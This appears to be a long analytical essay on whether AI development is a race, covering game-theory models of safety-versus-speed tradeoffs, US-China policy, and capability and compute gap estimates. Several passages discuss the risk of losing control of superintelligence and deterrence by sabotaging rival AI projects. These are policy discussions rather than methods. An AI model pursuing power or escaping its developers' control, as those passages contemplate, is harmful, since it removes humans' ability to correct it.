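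Competition can leave differences in place when they don't affect power. Sweden and the United States have kept very different welfare states for decades, though both run on electricity and computers. If two designs give their owners equal power, competition does not favor either one. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports the claim that somebody will adopt a powerful technology more strongly than the claim that the technology must take a particular form.

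The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how fierce the competition is and how large an advantage the technology confers. A monopoly, or an island kingdom with weak neighbours, can keep inferior methods for generations. A weapon that makes an army 1% stronger will hardly matter, because luck and good generals make more difference.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested the effect of competition by tracking the use of twenty major technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states than when a few dominated. Milner and Solstad explain this by arguing that established industries lobby against new technology, and governments give in unless they fear foreign rivals more. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931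 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under".

This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, though it does not bear on whether anyone had to invent the railway or the tractor. It also implies that the pressure varies over time, and that governments are freer to side with the people a new technology would hurt when they feel safe.

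Governments can also respond differently to the same pressure. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan successfully modernised its state while Qing China failed. Western navies threatened both countries, so the threat alone cannot explain the difference. Dafoe's account can accommodate this, because Japan defeated China in 1895 and the Qing dynasty fell in 1912. But several decades passed before China's rulers suffered the consequences of their choices, and hundreds of millions of people lived under those choices in the meantime.

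Competition probably narrows choice more for companies than for states. Conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, but competition puts companies out of business every day. An insurer that keeps employing people to write its letters while its rivals use a language model may have only a few years to find out whether customers will pay for the human writers.

### A race in which caution costs speed

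Selection among societies can take generations. To study how rivalry affects a decision a laboratory or government must make this year, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of the later work on AI races starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values a safe win of its own at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins,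 and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the second team accepts defeat, the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and could expect just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays when

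*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1, without giving a less careful team a reason to overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from accepting defeat and slightly less from overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.6, the second team would have expected 0.36 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from overtaking. When *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

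"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name for *e*, which measures the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of the gap between winning and disaster. A team that considers disaster far worse than losing has a low *e*, however much it dislikes its rival. If a team values winning at +1, losing at −1 and disaster at −100, then *e* is 2/101, or about 0.02, and a lead of 0.02 is enough for full safety. In the model, the risk is therefore greatest when the teams do not much fear a disaster or can hardly bear to lose.

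Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also examined what happens when teams know less about each other. Their analysis uses the range of capabilities, µ, because a wide range makes skill matter more and risk-taking matter less. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
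| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race to develop AI is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, but a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut would make any difference. Adding teams usually increases the danger. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

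Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and directing research towards approaches where taking risks saves little time. They do not recommend secrecy outright, because teams that hide their progress find it harder to reach agreements. All their results depend on the assumption that precautions slow teams down. If customers or soldiers refused to use unreliable systems, teams might lose little by being careful.

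### Dilemma or lack of trust?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both sides therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and races only because it fears the other will. The first column of numbers below comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The second changes only the reward for racing alone.

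| What the two states do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the assurance game, a state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because even a state certain that its rival will hold back gets 12 from racing and only 10 from holding back. A treaty would therefore need someone to punish cheats in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in an assurance game it may be enough for each side to see that the other is keeping its word.

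Katzke and Futerman believe that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would be an assurance game. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has good reason to attack that state's data centres before the system is complete. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own legislature and courts. A state that raced alone would run all these risks, so it would do better if both sides held back.

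The argument works against people who hold both assumptions, but governments may not see the payoffs this way. The leaders who would command the system might regard more power at home as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where a self-interested state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that if it stops, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. For such a state, restraint makes sense only if it can check what China is doing. They expect checking to be feasible because the project would need enormous data centres that other states could easily observe. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

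*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous superintelligence has to be before the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each state does better to stop if its rival has stopped. Suppose a win is worth *W*, a catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence counts as 0. If the rival has stopped, a state that builds alone gains *W* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*, so it does better to stop as well when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more highly than this suggests.

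The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, but this affects how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. On the essay's assumptions, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is about 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be about 71% sure. Two governments that both want a pause may therefore still race because each is so afraid of losing to the other.

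### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve two self-interested states. Each state either races or pauses, and a win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a paused rival, but by less when technological uncertainty, σ, is high. For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

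| Conditions | A mutual pause is stable | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* of at least 0.8 | *C* of at least 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* of at least 0.8 | *C* of at least 5.9 |

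Under the conditions in the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Since the catastrophe, *C*, might be human extinction, the ratio could easily exceed 1.6.

A lead makes agreement harder. If *C* is 2 and uncertainty is low, evenly matched states can sustain a pause in a winner-takes-all contest. But if one state has a lead of 0.2, it will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will race, because it now needs a *C* of about 3.6 to prefer pausing. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

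Some of the model's assumptions favour the moratorium. It assumes that a pause removes the entire risk and that one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence, so a moratorium only delays the prize. A real pause might last for decades or fail to make the technology safe. The first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38 if leaders believed that racing would gain them the same speed at a risk of only 1% rather than 15%.

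The danger that counts is the one leaders perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. But polls of the public are weak evidence of what presidents believe, and Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular account of the same work, they concede that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

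Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a compatible conclusion with a different model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. It also finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater, though countries may still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly suggests that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

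Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes this for a race already under way. Suppose the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, *V*, if its system is safe, which has probability π. Deployment costs *I*, and everyone loses *D* if the system fails. The leader then expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison and a state deploys as soon as π*V* exceeds *I*. If π is one half and *I* is 1, a state deploys once the prize is worth more than 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 10 or 10,000. With *D* at 100, deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 102. Tan calls the range between these thresholds, here 2 to 102, the "suicide region".

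This result assumes that the rival's system is exactly as dangerous as one's own, and that the rival will deploy if one waits. The first assumption does not hold in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the second team can win only by being less careful than the leader, so the prospect of disaster restrains it. Tan also considers a state that believes itself safer than its rival, and finds that a larger catastrophe gives it even more reason to deploy first. The second assumption rules out both sides waiting, which agreements between rivals try to make possible. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or sharing the prize, because neither side would gain by going first if the loser received half of it.

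Simulation games offer a limited test of these models. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies while AI advances. Races generally developed between the companies, which emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Companies usually sided with their own country. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but players found this difficult and often deceived each other.

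These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who ran the sessions between 2020 and 2024. The designers built the game around race-like conditions, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its results are not evidence that such conditions exist in the real world. But the players did not all behave like the states in Tan's model. Some reached agreements, usually because a government intervened. Several teams often achieved transformative AI at about the same time, which suggests that a winner-takes-all prize is a poor default assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that AI has no predetermined path.

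### Technological momentum

Earlier decisions can make it harder for a society to change course later, even if it has no rivals. Thomas Hughes proposed the idea of technological momentum as a compromise between determinism and social shaping. In his view, social shaping better describes young systems, while determinism better describes mature ones, around which money, jobs and institutions have grown.

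In 1969 he published a study of momentum in the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, the company BASF began making ammonia from gases at very high pressure, and during the war it expanded production enormously. After the war it had to find a new use for its specialised engineers and equipment. It used them to make methanol and then, after BASF had become part of the combine IG Farben, petrol from coal. When the price of oil collapsed in the Depression, this petrol could not compete. In 1933 IG Farben made a deal with Hitler's government, which guaranteed it a price and a market. Nobody at BASF had planned this in 1913, but each step made use of what was left from the previous one.

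AI is acquiring momentum on a much larger scale. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, The Next Web (October 2026) reported Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, as well as some unrelated items. According to the same report, the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

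Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and lasts five years. Before building it, a company needs to expect revenue of at least $3 billion a year, even if it pays no interest. After building it, the company will keep it open as long as revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. A safety rule that reduced revenue to $2 billion a year would therefore stop the company from building the centre, but would not make it close one it had already built.

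A long lease also binds a company, because the rent is due whether or not the building is in use. A company that agreed to slow its AI work would lose revenue but still owe nearly as much. Others come to depend on the spending too, including lenders, chip makers, builders, towns that tax the data centres and pensioners whose funds own the shares. Many will then have a reason to oppose limits on AI, even if they had no opinion about it before.

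Such commitments can make a rivalry harder to manage. In Katzke and Futerman's assurance game, mutual restraint has a payoff of 10, so each state needs to be only 11% sure that the other will show restraint. If both had so much invested in AI that the payoff fell to 3, each would need to be 50% sure.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that by the time people know what harm a technology does, it has become expensive to change. Companies are committing to data centres although nobody can confidently predict what AI will be doing in five years.

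But these commitments do not lock the companies in completely, because they can renegotiate contracts, sublet buildings or go bankrupt. Their spending also commits them to computing much more than to any particular use of it. The same data centre can be used to train a system that replaces accountants, to run a tutoring service or to test other models for faults. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, several companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but later owners used the cable for services that its builders had not planned. AI chips also need replacing long before the buildings that house them. A government that wants to influence what companies build will therefore find it easiest to act before they sign the leases, and will get further chances each time they have to buy new chips.

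## Is the development of AI a race?

Game-theory models of AI development assume that one competitor can finish first and gain by it. Competitors are literally in a race only if they are trying to reach the same finishing line and the winner gets something the losers cannot share. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were in a race by this standard, because both wanted to patent the telephone and only one could. Two countries bringing electricity to their farms are not in a race, even if one finishes twenty years before the other, because the slower country still gets electric light.

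The race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest that one side will win and the others lose, is usually about the United States and China. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that "race" implies a finishing line and a decisive edge for the winner. People also use the word for at least three different contests. States compete for military advantage. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors. Countries compete, more slowly, to spread AI through their economies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The spread of AI through an economy is the least like a race because one side's gain is not the other side's loss. For example, a Chinese hospital that reads scans faster does not make an American one worse off.

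### What Washington means by winning

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the administration hopes to achieve this by getting as much of the world as possible to use American technology. It proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging individual states from regulating AI and having the government buy more AI, above all for defence. David Sacks, an investor who was then the president's chief adviser on AI, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a distraction". AGI means AI that matches capable people at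 most mental tasks.

Sacks was describing a commercial contest, which has no finish line because customers can change suppliers. One country's sales can reduce the other's, since a ministry that has built its services on American chips and software is less likely to buy Chinese ones. But both countries can sell a lot of AI.

After ChatGPT appeared, several officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. To slow China down, they relied on export controls on advanced chips, which the administration had introduced in October 2022. The goal of reaching AGI first can conflict with the goal of making the world depend on American technology. The first is a reason to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, and the second is a reason to sell them there. The Trump administration has allowed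 some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

### When a few months could be decisive

The case for a real finishing line rests on AI that can do AI research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind an American one, and each laboratory's progress becomes ten times as fast once its AI can take over the research. By the time the Chinese laboratory reaches that point, the American one will have made seventy months, or nearly six years, of progress at the old speed. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, think the same tenfold increase in the speed of technological progress, a century's worth in a decade, is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

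The Chinese laboratory would still reach AGI seven months later. The lead would be decisive only if the Americans used those months to stop it, perhaps by disabling its data centres or by making China's nuclear weapons useless. The race ends when one side can prevent the other from catching up, which may happen well after AGI or never.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously but also collect reasons to doubt it. New ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect, however fast an AI thinks of them. Spies may steal the leader's methods. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If any of these doubts is right, a country that comes second may lose some money and prestige but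 keep its independence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could be decisive but doubt that rivals would let anyone win. They describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Katzke and Futerman also thought that a rival would have reason to attack a project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that states can already threaten such a project, for example with cyberattacks, and that expecting sabotage might deter a state from trying. They say that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and that they are not recommending attacks.

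Their account requires each state to notice a dangerous project in time and to be able to stop it. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop one, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. If the deterrence did work, no state could reach superintelligence alone, and a state that raced towards it would be wasting its money.

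### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, denies that China and the United States are racing towards the same goal. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

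Chinese policy documents support him. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for the use of new smart devices and AI agents, with a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors notes in Transformer that this plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit the country to any of them. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to OODA Loop, Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI and presented China as a partner to other countries when he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

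Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. But they have had far less money than American laboratories. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that real AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes the industry as more cautious about its chances of overtaking the United States than the headlines suggest.

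What a government publishes is weak evidence of its secret plans. Nobody could have learned of the Manhattan Project from American policy papers in 1943. Spending is harder to hide, and Transformer's better evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a large state programme to build AGI would need. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A government that wanted superintelligence but could not get the chips might behave much like one that did not want it. There is good evidence that China has no crash programme now, but much less about what Beijing would do if it had more chips or became convinced that the Americans were close.

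### Does it matter who invents it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the emphasis on being first is mistaken for general-purpose technologies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that such technologies make a country powerful by spreading through many industries over decades, so the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use them gains the most. In the late nineteenth century, European scientists led the Americans in much basic research. But the United States had a broad base of mechanical engineers who could adapt new machine tools to one industry after another, and its economy overtook Britain's. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so partly to America's larger supply of software engineers, who spread computing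 through the rest of the economy.

If AI follows this pattern, having the best model for seven months gives a country little advantage. Ding also finds that China is much better at producing research than at getting its firms to adopt new technology, so his argument doesn't suggest that China is winning either. "AI Plus" is an attempt to fix this weakness, but setting a target for adoption doesn't guarantee that firms will adopt AI.

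Several American commentators apply similar reasoning to current policy. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Burrows argues that for most sectors the ability to deploy AI widely matters far more than building ever-larger models. An article in The Cipher Brief extends this argument to the armed forces, which need tested, certified models built into working systems and may gain more from fielding these quickly than from owning the most capable model.

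All of Ding's cases concern technologies that needed people to install them. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, for example, so a country without engineers gained little from them. AI that could do an engineer's work would supply part of the skilled labour needed to adopt it, and the country that invented it might then also spread it through its economy fastest. Ding and those who expect a decisive lead therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will remain a tool that takes societies decades to absorb.

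### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. It found that every model at the top of this index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

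Then, in July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat leading American models in a blind test of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. The newsletter Interconnects estimated more modestly that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. By November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

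The answer also depends on the task. Kimi K3 matched American models at something web developers pay for, but it was well behind them at cyberattacks, a capability that armies want. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also measured whether models could exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 attempts on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

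The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller in percentages than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Epoch AI's index shows how a small percentage can correspond to many months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about 6% lower than the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. But OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind.

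Chinese models may be close to American ones partly because of copying. In distillation, a developer asks another developer's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. An interviewee at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that the White House and all three leading American laboratories have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. If they are right, the small gap shows that China can follow closely, but not that it could get ahead, because it would then have no better model to copy.

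The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Working for Epoch AI, they bought satellite images, counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

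This compares two sites, and comparisons of the two countries give very different results:

- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's, or 4%.
- Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, which gives China 43% of the American total.
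- Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers.

### Why everyone quotes the same numbers

People on opposite sides of the argument cite both the small gap in capability and the large gap in computing power.

| Evidence | Used in favour of competing harder | Used against the race narrative |
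|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are only months behind | Regulation would let China overtake | Nobody can hold a lead for long, so there is nothing to win |
| China has much less computing power | Export controls are working and should stay | China is not seriously trying to build superintelligence |

Sacks made the argument in the top left the day after Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he complained America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for government approval of new models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses the small gap between Chinese and American models to support the opposite conclusion. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month, and Chinese models within a few per cent of the best American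 ones cost about a tenth as much. In such a market, the advantage comes from using AI well.

People also use the computing gap to support different arguments. Another article from the Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. But some people doubt that chips matter so much, because the gap in capability is small. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" only days before Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3.

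These numbers measure the gap between the competitors, so they cannot settle the dispute over whether any of them can win for good. A seven-month lead could be decisive if AI is about to automate AI research and the leader can then shut out its rivals. If models are becoming a commodity, the lead only means that customers wait about seven months for a cheaper version.

The evidence is strongest for a commercial contest. American and Chinese companies are clearly trying to outdo each other, and they lose customers when they release late. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, and a Brookings podcast describes users, some of them American, switching to the cheaper Chinese models. The competition is fierce, but many firms can share the market, as they do in the car industry.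 The two countries are also competing to spread AI through their economies, which will take decades and in which both can do well. States compete over military AI too, as they do over other weapons, and no one expects a final winner. Some officials fear a race in which the first country to build superintelligence permanently dominates the other. That is the only one of these contests with a finish line and a prize that the loser cannot share, but it is still a forecast.

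### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States acted on that forecast by racing to superintelligence, it would face three dangers. It might not win, the race could lead to war, and the winner could lose control of what it had built. They consider the third danger potentially far worse than the other two.

They argue that an AI race could lead to war in several ways. Competition would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that feared losing its deterrent might let a machine decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rivals would also struggle to judge each other's strength. During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's missiles, but photographs don't show how capable an AI model is, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. States have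 also sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it was about to become much stronger. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of tension between the United States and China.

Rendall and colleagues themselves weaken this part of the case. They point out that most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a leader who does not believe in it will not start a war to prevent it. If so, the danger of war will grow as the evidence for superintelligence gets stronger.

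On loss of control, they share Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that precautions slow developers down. They add that a race would leave less time for safety research, divert money from it and encourage secrecy. It would also let the least cautious competitor set the level of risk for everyone, since a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe. They do not claim this is certain, and quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's view that nobody can be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

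Rendall and colleagues reserve their sharpest criticism for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that America should race for the sake of safety. With a healthy lead, he wrote, it could spend some months making its systems safe, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, that it would then give in or the United States could disarm it with acceptable losses, and that the United States would use its lead for safety, which they see little sign of under President Trump.

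Rendall and colleagues would prefer the United States to do more safety research and share the results, even with China, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system. For a similar reason, the Americans told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI's capabilities, because better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually.

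The first of the three dangers is the weakest reason not to race, because a country that holds back can also be overtaken. It counts against racing only if American restraint makes China less likely to race, so Rendall and colleagues depend on the evidence that China has not started. They make a good case that neither government is yet behaving as the two superpowers did over the atomic bomb, when they worked in secrecy and strictly controlled technology. But their advice is mainly for governments, and the strongest evidence is for a contest between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have reason to hurry if China gave up on superintelligence.

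## Do stories about a race make the race worse?

Developers and ministers who believe that China and the United States are racing to build superintelligence will act on that belief, even if there is no race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore assessed the dangers of race talk as well as those of an actual race. They worried that such talk would encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, make rivals less willing to work together and raise the risk of conflict.

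Corner-cutting is the most direct of these effects. Suppose a laboratory has planned two months of tests for a new model, and its director hears that a Chinese competitor will release a similar one in three weeks. If she believes it, she may cut the tests to two weeks, and the risk to the public will be the same whether or not the competitor exists. Governments can reason the same way, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude towards falling behind high enmity in their race model. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) applied the argument to armed forces, which might rush unsafe systems into service because they thought everyone else was doing so.

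Race talk can also make cooperation look disloyal. In 2026 Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, and according to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The same article reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained about the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said it had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

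A government that takes the story of an AI race literally, and expects the winner to dominate it for good, has a reason to strike first. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns American executives that China might believe their talk of dominance and try to pre-empt it.

All three effects are plausible, but a few anecdotes cannot show that hostile language caused the harm. The United States and China also disagree over Taiwan, trade and human rights, and those disputes could produce both the hostile language and the hostile policies. If so, milder language would change little.

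### The security dilemma

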